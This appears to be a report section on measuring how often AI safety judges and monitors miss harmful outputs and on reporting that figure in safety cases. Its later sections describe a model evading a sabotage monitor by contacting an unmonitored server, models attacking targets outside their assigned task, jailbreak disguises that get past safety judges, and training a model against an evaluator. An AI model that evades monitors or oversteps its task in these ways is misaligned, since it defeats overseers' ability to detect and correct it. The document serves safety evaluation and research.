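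Suppose half of the 20 most convincing disinformation articles cite evidence and half appeal to emotion. If a judge catches nine of the articles that cite evidence and two of the emotional ones, its recall is 55% overall but 20% for emotional articles. Someone could usually get disinformation past this judge by writing emotionally.

Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, found another bias by testing models on 27,756 persuasive arguments that took different sides on subjective, harmful and false claims. Even when told to judge only the rhetoric, models scored a bare assertion higher than a well-crafted argument against it if the assertion matched what they had learned in training. Inflated scores for claims the model accepts accounted for 88% of the failures.

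The study measures bias between arguments, not recall. How that bias affects recall depends on which outputs the judge is scoring. If every output makes a false claim that the model rejects, all the scores may drop by a similar amount, and lowering the threshold would fix the problem. If some outputs make true claims and others make false ones, the false ones will rank below true ones that are equally persuasive. A team that reads the 100 highest-scoring outputs would then see too few of the persuasive falsehoods it was looking for.

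Biases like these can also affect comparisons between models. Dementaviciute and colleagues compared nine tests of persuasiveness and found that the rankings differed so much that seven models each came first on at least one test. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two tests and last on another.

Refusals explain part of the disagreement. The researchers scored each refused attempt as zero, and models that refused some tasks but not others lowered the agreement between tests by about a quarter. Most refusals occurred on tests of manipulation. A model that refused 95 of 100 manipulative tasks and scored 0.9 on the other five would average 0.045 and rank below a model that always complied and scored 0.1, even though those five successes might be the most dangerous outputs in the test. The study doesn't measure tail recall because it ranks models, not individual outputs.

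### Recall on harmful responses

Audits of safety judges come closer to measuring tail recall, because people can label a response as harmful without waiting for a reader to react. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested seven safety judges on 35,508 Chinese-language responses to harmful requests that the team had disguised in various ways. About 20% of the responses with a clear label were unsafe. The table's last row, which is not in the paper, shows what a judge that flagged nothing would have scored.

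| Judge | Recall | False positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard | 64% | 12% | 83% |
| MD-Judge | 47% | 8% | 83% |
| Qwen3Guard | 45% | 7% | 84% |
| PolyGuard | 43% | 69% | 34% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 43% | 8% | 82% |
| NeMo Guard | 26% | 6% | 81% |
| WildGuard | 23% | 3% | 82% |
| Flags nothing | 0% | 0% | 80% |

Six of the seven judges have an accuracy between 81% and 84%, barely better than a judge that flags nothing, but their recall ranges from 23% to 64%. The seventh, PolyGuard, flagged safe responses more often than unsafe ones.

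Even the 64% figure is recall for all unsafe responses, some of which were mild. The paper's examples include a faithful translation of a sentence that calls smoking one of life's pleasures. A judge could miss many responses like that and still catch every set of working weapon instructions, or it could catch the mild responses and miss the weapon instructions. The published recall figures don't distinguish between the two cases.

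In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, Said and Sani (2025) report a much better result. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge 1,440 responses to harmful requests in English and Hausa, a West African language, and two experts labelled 270 of them. The judge agreed with the experts on 234. Its 36 errors were 26 harmful responses it missed and 10 false alarms.

The paper's judge missed about 13% of harmful responses, with a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 19%. The paper reports a false negative rate of 9.6%, which it describes as missing one in ten violations, because it divides the 26 misses by all 270 responses, including the harmless ones. The correct denominator is the number of harmful responses, which the paper does not print but which can be calculated from its other figures. Ten false alarms and a precision of 94.4% imply about 168 correct flags, and adding the 26 misses gives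 about 194 harmful responses. The reported false positive rate of 3.7% has the same problem, since ten false alarms among about 76 harmless responses is also about 13%.

The mistake is fairly small here only because 72% of the sample was harmful. If only 40 of 270 responses were harmful and the judge missed 26 of them, the same method would still give a miss rate of 9.6%, but the true rate would be 65%.

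A recall of 87% is high compared with the results on Chinese responses, though the difference could come from the requests, the language, the judge or the labels. The misses also matter more than their number suggests, because a developer could hardly have found them by checking the verdicts the judge was unsure about. Said and Sani say the misses involved subtle harm, and the judge's average confidence across all its verdicts was 0.99.

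The judge may also have been too lenient with a model from its own family. In a set of 150 responses from three models, it called 26% of Gemini 3 Pro's responses safe, while GPT-4o called 18% of them safe. Both judges called 40% of Claude's responses safe. But if the 150 responses were split evenly between the models, the gap of eight percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro comes from only four responses.

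### Harm type and language

In the Chinese audit, two ways of disguising a request drew unsafe responses most often, and together they produced about a quarter of all the unsafe responses. No judge caught more than 26% of the unsafe responses to either disguise, and some caught about 1%.

Yang and colleagues also compared the judges across seven categories of harm. Disagreement with the reference labels was higher for disguised requests than for plain ones in 45 of the 49 combinations of judge and category. But the low disagreement on plain requests is weak evidence that the judges work well there. Only 39 of the 2,152 responses to plain requests were unsafe, so a judge that flagged nothing would have disagreed with the labels less than 2% of the time.

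Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, tested whether six judges gave the same verdict after a question and its response were translated from English into five other languages. They used 300 questions about automated decisions and regulated advice, such as financial advice, and 56 about violence, self-harm, crime and similar subjects. They measured consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement but works with any number of ratings.

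| Judge | Alpha for safety, decisions and advice | Alpha for safety, violence and similar |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.46 | 0.80 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.29 | 0.75 |
| Command-A | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o-mini | undefined | 0.50 |

GPT-4o-mini, which had also written all the responses, gave every response about decisions and advice the same safety verdict, so its alpha is undefined. Command-A's verdicts on advice matched across languages 98.7% of the time, but its alpha was only 0.09. It used one verdict for nearly everything and rarely gave the other to the same response in more than one language. Since a translation should be as safe as the original, at least some of the verdicts that differed between languages must be wrong.

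All five judges with a figure for each group were more consistent on violence and similar subjects, perhaps partly because these responses were easy to judge. The model that wrote them mostly refused or gave standard warnings, and a refusal is easier to recognise in six languages than harmful instructions are. The study had no human labels, so it did not measure recall for either group, and a judge that made the same errors in every language would have had an alpha of 1.

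### Whether planted failures stand for real ones

The most favourable result comes from a September 2026 audit in education, in which 21 deployed evaluators caught every case in a synthetic set of egregious failures while precision rose from 0.6% to 49%. That increase cuts the number of false alarms reviewers read for every real failure from about 166 to about one, which could make human review practical where it had not been.

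Catching every planted case also shows that the evaluators work on blatant failures, where some of the judges in other audits might fail. The strength of this evidence depends first on the number of cases. An evaluator that catches all of 20 cases has a recall of at least 86% on such cases, with 95% confidence, and one that catches all of 100 has a recall of at least 97%. Each evaluator needs enough cases of its own. If 100 cases are spread over 21 evaluators, each gets only about five, and catching all five shows a recall of at least 55%.

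Recall on planted cases may not predict recall on real failures, because a person or model asked to write an egregious failure will usually write an obvious one. Real failures may be subtle, or buried in a long and otherwise good answer.

This matters most when developers try to raise precision. The easiest way is to raise the threshold, which makes the evaluator miss real failures with middling scores first and blatant ones last. Suppose 0.1% of outputs are real failures, and the evaluator's scores average 0 for harmless outputs, 2.5 for real failures, and 7 for planted failures. Suppose also that each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

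| Threshold | Precision on real outputs | Recall of planted failures | Recall of real failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.02 | 0.6% | 100% | 93% |
| 3.65 | 49% | 99.96% | 13% |

With the higher threshold, the evaluator would still have a 98% chance of catching every failure in a planted set of 50. The developer would see precision rise from 0.6% to 49% with no loss of recall on the planted failures, even though the evaluator had gone from catching nearly all real failures to missing most of them.

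Nothing suggests that this happened in the education audit, and a real improvement would produce the same rise in precision. If developers rewrote an evaluator's instructions so that its false positive rate fell from 15% to 0.1%, precision would also rise to 49%, and recall of real failures could stay at 93%. Telling the two cases apart would require human labels on real outputs that the evaluator passed.

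Developers can make planted cases more informative without labelling thousands of outputs. They can base the cases on failures that users reported, and vary the difficulty from obvious to hard for experts to spot. They can also compare the evaluator's scores on planted cases with its scores on confirmed real failures. If planted cases average 9 out of 10 and confirmed failures average 6, the planted ones are too easy. If the confirmed failures are ones the evaluator flagged, the comparison still overstates its performance, because the failures it missed would have scored lower.

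### A rare category and a panel of eight

In *From Repetition to Recognition*, Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues (2026) tested whether a panel of judges could replace people in finding new disinformation narratives. They used a program to write one-sentence summaries of claims it found in collections of disinformation. Two annotators decided whether each summary was a recognisable disinformation narrative and, if so, whether it matched one on an existing list. The team then gave the same task to eight judges, made by running two models with four personas each, such as a fact-checker and a political scientist.

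The judges seemed to agree with people about as well as people agreed with each other on whether a summary was a disinformation narrative at all. Across four sets of summaries, kappa was 0.53 to 0.64 between the judges' majority and the humans, and 0.50 to 0.58 between the two humans. However, the comparison favours the judges because their kappa includes only summaries with a clear majority on each side. This excludes every summary the two humans disagreed about, while the kappa between the humans includes them all.

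The panel did much worse on narratives that covered a familiar topic but matched nothing on the list, the category that mattered most for discovery. In the largest set, at least one annotator put 76 of the 392 summaries in this category.

| Votes required, out of eight | Summaries the panel chose | Also chosen by a human | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 103 | 41 | 54% | 40% |
| 4 | 76 | 36 | 47% | 47% |
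| 8 | 22 | 12 | 16% | 55% |

When the panel had to be unanimous, it found only 12 of the 76. Even when a single vote was enough, it missed 35.

The human annotators agreed on only 22 of the 76 summaries, so their labels are far from a perfect reference. One annotator found 22 of the 48 that the other chose, or 46%, so the panel's 54% recall may be no worse than a person's. The panel looks weaker on a smaller category, narratives outside the collection's usual topics. Of the 53 summaries that at least one annotator put there, the panel found 14 when one vote was enough and four when the vote had to be unanimous. These categories are uncommon but not especially severe, so the results show that a panel's recall can fall sharply on rare items but don't measure its recall of the most harmful ones.

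### Why judges with shared errors add little recall

Lowering the number of required votes from four to one added 27 summaries to the panel's list, but only five of them matched a human's choice. Adding judges would help more if they made different mistakes, but these eight often made the same ones. On the basic question, the two models agreed with each other (kappa 0.76 to 0.83) much more than either agreed with the humans. Xu et al. and Chen et al. also found that AI judges agreed more with each other than with people.

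Even if they shared no errors, two good judges could agree with each other more than either agreed with a single person, because human ratings are noisy and a judge usually gives much the same answer each time. But random noise would not make judges underrate emotional writing, or make every safety judge miss the same two kinds of disguised request. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also found judges that were nearly unanimous and usually wrong on certain requests. Many models learn from similar text and get similar safety training, which may be why they fail in similar ways.

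Averaging scores from several judges removes only the errors they don't share. If each of k judges correlates with people at r, and with each other judge at c, their average correlates with people at

R = r / √((1 + (k − 1) × c) / k)

Suppose eight judges' scores each correlate with people's ratings at 0.40. If the judges correlate with each other at 0.80, their average score correlates with people's ratings at only 0.44, and adding more judges could not raise that above 0.45. If they correlate with each other at 0.30, their average score correlates with people's ratings at 0.64. If scores are jointly normal and 1% of outputs are flagged, a single judge would catch about 9% of the worst 1%, the panel of similar judges 10%, and the more varied panel 21%.

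Voting has the same limit. Suppose three judges each have a recall of 60%, and the panel flags an output when enough of them flag it.

| Errors | Recall, any one vote | Recall, two votes | Recall, all three votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses are unrelated | 94% | 65% | 22% |
| No judge can recognise 30% of harmful outputs | 70% | 66% | 44% |
| All three miss the same outputs | 60% | 60% | 60% |

If three judges' misses are unrelated to one another, a panel that needs only one vote to flag an output catches 94% of harmful outputs. If 30% of harmful outputs are of a kind that no judge recognises, the panel can catch at most 70%, however many judges vote. In both cases, a panel that needs all three votes catches fewer. Unanimous panels are therefore poorly suited to finding severe harm, although they are useful for picking out a few reliable examples.

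Lowering the threshold for flagging an output raises both recall and false alarms, whether the judge is a single model or a panel. Qwen3Guard can label a response "disputed" instead of safe or unsafe. When Yang and colleagues counted disputed responses as unsafe, Qwen3Guard's recall rose from 45% to 60% and its false positive rate from 7% to 15%. A fifth of their responses were unsafe, so the change added about two false alarms for each extra unsafe response caught. If the rates stayed the same on 10,000 outputs with 20 harmful ones, the change would catch three more harmful outputs and add about 810 false alarms. That might be worthwhile if the harmful outputs were weapon instructions, but not if they were rude jokes.

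A developer deciding whether a panel is worth its cost should compare it with one judge whose threshold is lowered until it flags the same number of outputs. A panel that flags on any single vote can seem to have better recall just because it flags more. The same problem often arises when a panel's judges disagree. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled most responses about decisions and advice unsafe, far more than the other judges did. On those responses, a panel that needed only one vote would mostly repeat Haiku's verdicts.

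Errors that AI models share can distort an audit as well as a panel. Yang and colleagues first had three strong AI models label each response. When all three agreed, the researchers accepted the label and had experts check a random 20% of these cases. If the three models and the judge under test all missed the same harmful response, there was an 80% chance that no expert checked it, and the audit would then count it as a safe response that the judge had correctly passed. The measured recall of 23% to 64% could therefore be too high.

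A developer can test directly whether two judges share errors by using harmful outputs that people found through random sampling. In the first example of 10,000 outputs, the evaluator missed eight of the 20 harmful ones. A second judge that also had 60% recall would catch about five of those eight if its misses were unrelated to the first judge's. If it caught only one, the two judges would share most of their errors, and the developer would do better to add a different kind of check, such as user complaints or human review of a random sample. Eight misses are too few for a firm conclusion, so the test needs harmful outputs from several batches.

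## Reporting tail recall in a safety case

Developers can use an evaluator's measured recall to help decide whether a model is safe enough to release, and can set out that decision in a safety case. Not knowing the recall matters most there, because "we found no severe harm" could mean either that the model produced none or that the evaluator missed it.

### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case starts with a main claim. The developer breaks it into smaller claims, argues that together they establish the main one, and supports each with evidence such as test results. In an example from *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025), the main claim is that deploying a model does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. The two smaller claims are that the model would not help attackers carry out conventional cyberattacks in any realistic setting, and that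 it poses no risk of novel ones.

A safety case can rely on AI evaluators in several kinds of argument. If the developer argues that a model lacks a dangerous ability, an evaluator may have graded the model's test answers. If the developer argues that safeguards would contain the model, an evaluator may be one of those safeguards. If the developer argues that people can trust the model not to use its abilities for harm, an evaluator may have read the transcripts in which nobody found misbehaviour.

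Suppose a developer claims that its model almost never produces harmful answers. As evidence, it reports that an evaluator read 10,000 answers, and that people checked every answer the evaluator flagged and found none of those harmful. This evidence supports the claim only if the evaluator would have flagged a harmful answer had there been one, and that premise is easy to leave out.

### How recall changes the upper bound

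If the evaluator never misses, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that fewer than 3 in 10,000 answers are harmful, or 0.03%. If it catches only a share r of harmful answers, the test limits how often the model produces a harmful answer that the evaluator also catches. The bound on the harm rate p is then

p < 3 / (n × r)

where n is the number of answers tested. In the earlier example where people labelled 2,500 of 100,000 outputs, recall could have been as low as 54%. With that figure, the bound rises from 0.03% to 0.056%. For a service that gives a million answers a day, that means up to 560 harmful answers instead of 300.

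The best estimate of recall in that example was 75%, which would give a bound of 0.04%. But a bound should hold even if the estimate was too high by chance, so the developer has to use the lower end of the interval.

The developer can claim the 0.056% figure with only 92.5% confidence, rather than 95%, because it could be wrong in two ways. There is a 5% chance that the 10,000 answers contained so little harm that the bound is too low. There is also a 2.5% chance that recall is below 54%, the lower end of its two-sided 95% interval. The chance of at least one of these errors is at most their sum, 7.5%.

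To reach 95% confidence, the developer can allow a 2.5% risk of error for the count and 2.5% for recall. The 3 in the formula then becomes 3.7, because a count that averages 3.7 has a 2.5% chance of being zero, and the bound becomes 0.068%. Allowing 4% for the count and 1% for recall gives a slightly lower bound here, 0.063%. The developer should choose the split before seeing the results.

A full safety case has many other premises, and each adds some doubt. Barrett and colleagues use a method called Assurance 2.0, in which developers and outside critics look for reasons to doubt an argument, then resolve them or justify the risk that remains. They applied it to a small part of a cyber safety case with seven components. For 95% confidence in the whole, each component needed 99.3% confidence. Seven doubts of 0.7% add up to 4.9%, just under the 5% allowed.

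By that standard, the calculation above is too generous, because its two premises use up the whole 5% and leave nothing for the other five components. If each of the two had to reach 99.3%, recall could be as low as 50% and the bound on harm would be about 0.1%, more than three times the figure for a perfect evaluator.

Barrett and colleagues also propose using a panel of language models as experts to estimate the probabilities in a safety case. That would be a poor way to estimate a judge's recall, because the panel might share the judge's blind spots, and people can measure recall directly.

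### When recall could be near zero

The bound gets worse quickly as the lowest plausible recall falls. This table uses the simple formula, without splitting the risk of error:

| Lowest plausible recall | Upper bound from 10,000 answers | Answers needed for a bound of 0.03% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.03% | 10,000 |
| 54% | 0.056% | 18,500 |
| 20% | 0.15% | 50,000 |
| 1% | 3% | 1 million |
| 0.03% | 100% | 33 million |
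| 0% | None | No number is enough |

If recall is at least 54%, the developer can make up for the misses by running the evaluator on 18,500 answers instead of 10,000, which takes little extra compute. But if recall could be as low as 0.03%, finding nothing in 10,000 answers is consistent with every answer being harmful. A developer whose staff have only checked flagged answers can't rule out recall this low, because they don't know how many harmful answers the evaluator missed.

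A developer can still get a useful bound by having people label some of the new model's answers at random. If they label m of the n answers and find no harm, and the evaluator covers the rest, the bound is

p < 3 / (m + r × (n − m))

With 2,000 labels, the bound is 0.047% if recall is at least 54%. If recall could be zero, the bound is 0.15%, which comes from the labels alone. An evaluator that reads all 10,000 answers gives a better bound than 2,000 random labels only if its recall is above 20%.

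An average recall can also hide a recall of zero for one kind of harm. Suppose 54% of harmful answers give dangerous instructions and 46% encourage self-harm, and an evaluator catches all the dangerous instructions but none of the answers that encourage self-harm. Its recall is 54%, but if it flags nothing when testing a new model, that result gives no information about self-harm. Even the bound on total harm holds only if the new model produces the two kinds of harm in the same proportions.

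### What to report

None of the standards described in this report sets a format for reporting tail recall, so the table below is a proposed format that combines the methods from earlier sections. The entries describe an invented chatbot. Its developer measured recall on version 1, found no harm in 10,000 answers from version 2, and now wants to make a claim about version 2. The totals come from the earlier example of 100,000 outputs, and the split by severity and harm type is invented.

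| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Fewer than 7 in 10,000 of version 2's answers are harmful (95% confidence) |
| Definition of the tail | Harm rated 7 or more out of 10, with 9 or more counted as severe |
| Human reference | Three trained raters per answer, who don't know the evaluator's verdict, plus two more for any answer that one of them calls harmful |
| Population sampled | 100,000 of version 1's answers to randomly chosen English queries from real users |
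| Evaluator | Model version, prompt and threshold |
| Labels per stratum | 500 of 1,000 flagged answers (300 harmful) and 2,000 of 99,000 unflagged answers (4 harmful) |
| Overall recall | 75% (54% to 92%) |
| Recall by severity | Severe: 55% (18% to 98%). Less severe: 78% (55% to 95%) |
| Recall by harm type | Dangerous instructions: 89% (59% to over 99%). Encouraging self-harm: 57% (32% to 87%) |
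| Review budget | Staff read every flagged answer, about 1,000 per 100,000 |
| Description of the misses | Three encouraged self-harm in a sympathetic tone, and one, rated severe, gave dangerous instructions inside a story |
| The figure lapses if | The model, evaluator or threshold changes, a new style of attack appears, or anyone trains the model against the evaluator |

The severity row matters most. Only one of the four misses was severe, so recall for severe answers could be from 18% to 98%. (These intervals treat the number of caught answers as exact, so the true uncertainty is a little larger.) If version 2 produces the same mix of harm as version 1, the overall bound covers severe answers too. But if safety training removed the milder harm and left the severe harm, the bound would have to use 18% recall, which would raise it from 0.068% to about 0.21%.

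The review budget belongs in the table because people have to read an answer to confirm that it is harmful. If staff had time for only half of the flagged answers and chose them at random, the share of harmful answers they found would fall from 75% to about 38% with the same evaluator.

Describing the misses helps readers decide whether the recall figure applies to them. Four misses are too few to establish a pattern, but three sympathetic messages about self-harm among them would worry a companionship app's developers.

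### When a recall figure lapses

Recall measured on version 1 of a model may not apply to version 2. Fiedler found that one judge's error rates differed greatly between two models' answers to the same kind of question. The safest approach is to label a new sample for each major version. A smaller sample gives a wider interval but can still reveal a large drop.

Changing the threshold also changes recall. Anthropic reports that it updated the safeguards on Claude Fable 5.1 so that they wrongly block fewer requests than Fable 5's did at launch. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes tuning classifiers to avoid both false alarms and misses. After an update like this, a developer has to measure recall again to find out whether reducing false alarms increased misses.

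When the evaluator is updated, the developer can sometimes reuse the existing labels. The labels describe the answers, so the developer can run the new evaluator on the same answers and estimate its recall with the original sampling weights. A new attack style requires new answers, since the old sample may not contain any examples. In the Chinese-language audit by Yang and colleagues, for example, two disguises usually got past even the judge with the best overall recall.

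Training against the evaluator is the most misleading of these changes, because the results can look better while recall falls. Suppose a model produces 100 harmful answers and the evaluator catches 60. The developer then trains the model to avoid whatever the evaluator flags, which removes 90% of the answers it would have caught and none of the others. The evaluator now catches six of the remaining 46. Flags have fallen by 90% but harmful answers by only 54%, and recall has dropped from 60% to 13%. A developer who still assumed 60% recall would estimate that ten harmful answers remained, rather than 46.

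Developers can lower this risk by keeping training and evaluation apart. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training the model to refuse dangerous biology requests separately from training the classifiers that guard it, so that the two are less likely to fail together. Their errors may still be related, since both may learn from similar examples.

### What existing standards ask for

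*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a standard, developed with advice from 23 experts, for reporting tests of a model's chemical and biological abilities. Under this standard, if a model graded the test answers, the developer must say whether anyone validated the grader against human experts or another automated grader. For full credit, the developer must also give a measure of agreement, such as Cohen's kappa or Spearman's correlation, or explain why there was no validation.

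A developer can meet this requirement without measuring recall. In the standard's model answer, three experts grade a random sample of 192 of the 1,920 responses, their average correlation with the grader is about 0.8, and the experts report no egregious errors. If the grader had made serious mistakes on four of the 1,920 responses, the sample would have a 66% chance of including none of them.

That is a smaller problem for STREAM than for a claim that harm is absent. Ability tests usually produce an average score, so a few grading errors hardly change the result. Errors matter more if the developer wants to show that a model can never do something, because a single correct answer that the grader marked wrong could disprove the claim. A report on tail recall would also benefit from STREAM's other requirements, such as stating the number and qualifications of human graders, how they settled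 disagreements, and which results would rule a dangerous ability in or out.

AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, comes closer to tail recall. It uses a panel of models to judge whether a chatbot's responses break safety rules (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025, *AILUMINATE*). The team designed the panel to minimise the false-safe rate, a miss rate that measures how often the panel passes a response that breaks the rules. They use this rate to calculate how much worse a chatbot's true score could be, and they say that evaluator error was the largest source of error they observed.

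The false-safe rate covers all violations, mild and severe, so it can't show whether the panel misses the worst ones. The scoring counts a response as either violating or not, though the team suggests a graded scale for future versions.

Most AILuminate grades compare a chatbot with a reference system, so the panel's misses cancel out if it misses the same share of violations for both. They don't cancel for the top grade, "Excellent", which requires that at most 0.1% of a chatbot's responses violate the rules. The official test has 1,000 prompts for each of 12 types of hazard. Even with a perfect evaluator, finding no violations in 1,000 responses gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the violation rate, three times the limit for the top grade, so a result of no violations on one hazard is weaker evidence than the grade suggests. With recall as low as 54%, the bound would be 0.56%.

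According to McCaslin and colleagues, tests for dangerous abilities are a key component of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and of companies' own safety policies. A regulator who receives a report that a test found no dangerous abilities would need to know the grader's recall to judge how much the result means.

### What system cards disclose

OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra, its published report on the model's safety tests, contains a good example of a "none found" result. OpenAI had the model redo the last step of 54,218 real coding tasks from its own staff, with simulated tools. A monitor then rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. It gave 34 tasks a rating of 3, for actions such as extracting a secret key without permission. It gave none a 4, the rating for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan.

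If the monitor never missed such a plan, the rule of three would give an upper bound on the rate of about 1 in 18,000. If its recall could be as low as 10%, the bound would be about 1 in 1,800. OpenAI reports that the monitor has given a 4 only by mistake or in synthetic tests. Those tests can show whether the monitor recognises planted cases, but there are no known real cases on which to measure recall.

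The card also compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which received 73 ratings of 3 on the same tasks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) cites Astra's lower flag count to support the claim that it is better aligned. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* objects to this kind of inference and argues that a developer who means "better on the evals" should say that.

The comparison requires the monitor to have similar recall for both models, and results in the card cast doubt on this. OpenAI identified the misbehaviour by judging the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. In other tests, Astra's chain of thought contained less evidence of misbehaviour than Sol's, and monitors that could see both reasoning and actions also did worse on Astra. Suppose all the flags were correct and the monitor caught 80% of Sol's serious misbehaviour. Astra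 would then be the worse model if the monitor caught less than 37% of Astra's. Nothing in the card suggests a drop that large, but a smaller drop could account for part of the improvement.

OpenAI does describe some misses. In one test, it told Astra to secretly sabotage company systems during a normal coding task. Astra once sent requests to an unmonitored server and presented this as a permitted test, and the monitor did not flag it. When OpenAI used a monitor that was designed for high recall and could see everything, Astra's evasion rate was close to zero. This is good evidence about sabotage on request, but a model that misbehaves without being told to might do so less obviously.

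OpenAI also tests its monitors for dangerous requests on hard, expert-validated examples from real traffic, past investigations and synthetic conversations. Recall on these examples is useful, but it may be higher than recall in normal use because the examples can't include real cases that nobody has found.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) shows why a very precise rate still needs a recall figure. OpenAI estimated from automatic labels that 99.9534% of the model's outputs would not violate its harassment policy, a violation rate of 0.0466%. If the labeller caught only 54% of violations and raised no false alarms, the true rate would be 0.086%. If it wrongly flagged one in 2,100 harmless outputs, the true rate could be close to zero. OpenAI uses these estimates mainly to check whether a new model is much worse than the last, which only requires the labeller's error rates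 to stay steady. In a separate test of monitors, OpenAI advises caution about recall because there were relatively few positive cases.

Some developers report what they found when searching for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, or how hard they searched. Anthropic states that it has "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1. OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated search for jailbreaks in Astra used 200,000 GPU-hours. More effort makes a search more likely to produce a successful attack, but the search still fails if the evaluator doesn't recognise the success. Success is easier to recognise in cyberattacks, because a program can often check whether an exploit works. OpenAI used such a check to help rate how serious a jailbreak was, which avoids relying on a judge's opinion of the text.

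A clean result also applies only to the situations tested. Astra never attacked a decoy server that OpenAI had planted in one set of hacking tasks. But in different simulated tasks run by the UK AI Security Institute, Astra attacked targets outside the assignment in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in two of 500 runs when they ruled out such access more clearly.

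### Objections

Labels for one kind of harm can cost little. If three raters each spent a minute on each of 2,500 answers, they would need 125 hours in total, which would cost £1,400 at the £11.20 an hour used earlier. If three specialists each took five minutes per answer and charged £100 an hour, the cost would be £62,500. At an assumed £1 per GPU-hour, OpenAI's search for jailbreaks would have cost £200,000.

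The objection is stronger for severe harm. In the invented example, labelling 8,000 unflagged answers instead of 2,000 would raise the lowest plausible recall for severe answers only from 18% to about 32%, if people kept finding misses at the same rate. It would cost about £212,500 if specialists did the labelling. A developer with a dozen kinds of harm to cover couldn't do this for all of them, so it makes sense to start with the harms that the safety case claims are absent.

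Some of the worst outputs are also unsafe to label. Experts can read material in a secure setting that would be unethical to show the public, as described earlier, but they can't confirm some dangers without an experiment, such as whether a new virus would spread. For one of Astra's biology tests, OpenAI had the model predict how well certain bat coronaviruses would enter cells, and compared its predictions with lab results from modified viruses that can't reproduce. Developers could similarly check a judge on safe material, but they would have to assume that its recall is similar for dangerous material.

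Recall is even harder to measure for catastrophic outputs, because there may be none to sample. If there are none, the correct entry in the table is "not measured". A developer can add results from planted cases, but real cases may be harder to catch, so the safety case also needs an argument that doesn't depend on the evaluator. Barrett and colleagues suggest that several different arguments for the same claim might make high confidence easier to reach.

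A developer can argue that the model lacks the ability to cause the harm. In another biology test, Astra predicted how mutations would affect a human protein and scored 0.40, below the danger threshold of 0.60. OpenAI scored the predictions against lab measurements, so the result doesn't depend on a judge's recall. But the developer has to show that the test is a good proxy for the dangerous task, and OpenAI describes its threshold as preliminary.

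Finally, publishing misses could help attackers. If a developer reveals that its evaluator rarely catches instructions hidden in stories, people will hide their requests in stories. Developers already withhold some details for this reason. MLCommons keeps the make-up of its panel secret so that nobody can use it to get a perfect score without being perfectly safe. OpenAI publishes only a summary of its internal report on safeguards, partly because the full version could help attackers.

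Publishing a recall figure reveals much less than describing the misses. The developer could publish overall recall and the lowest recall for any kind of harm, without naming that harm. McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving sensitive details to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and including a statement from it in the public report. The same arrangement would work for misses. In its statement, the third party should say whether it read the missed outputs or only the developer's description of them.
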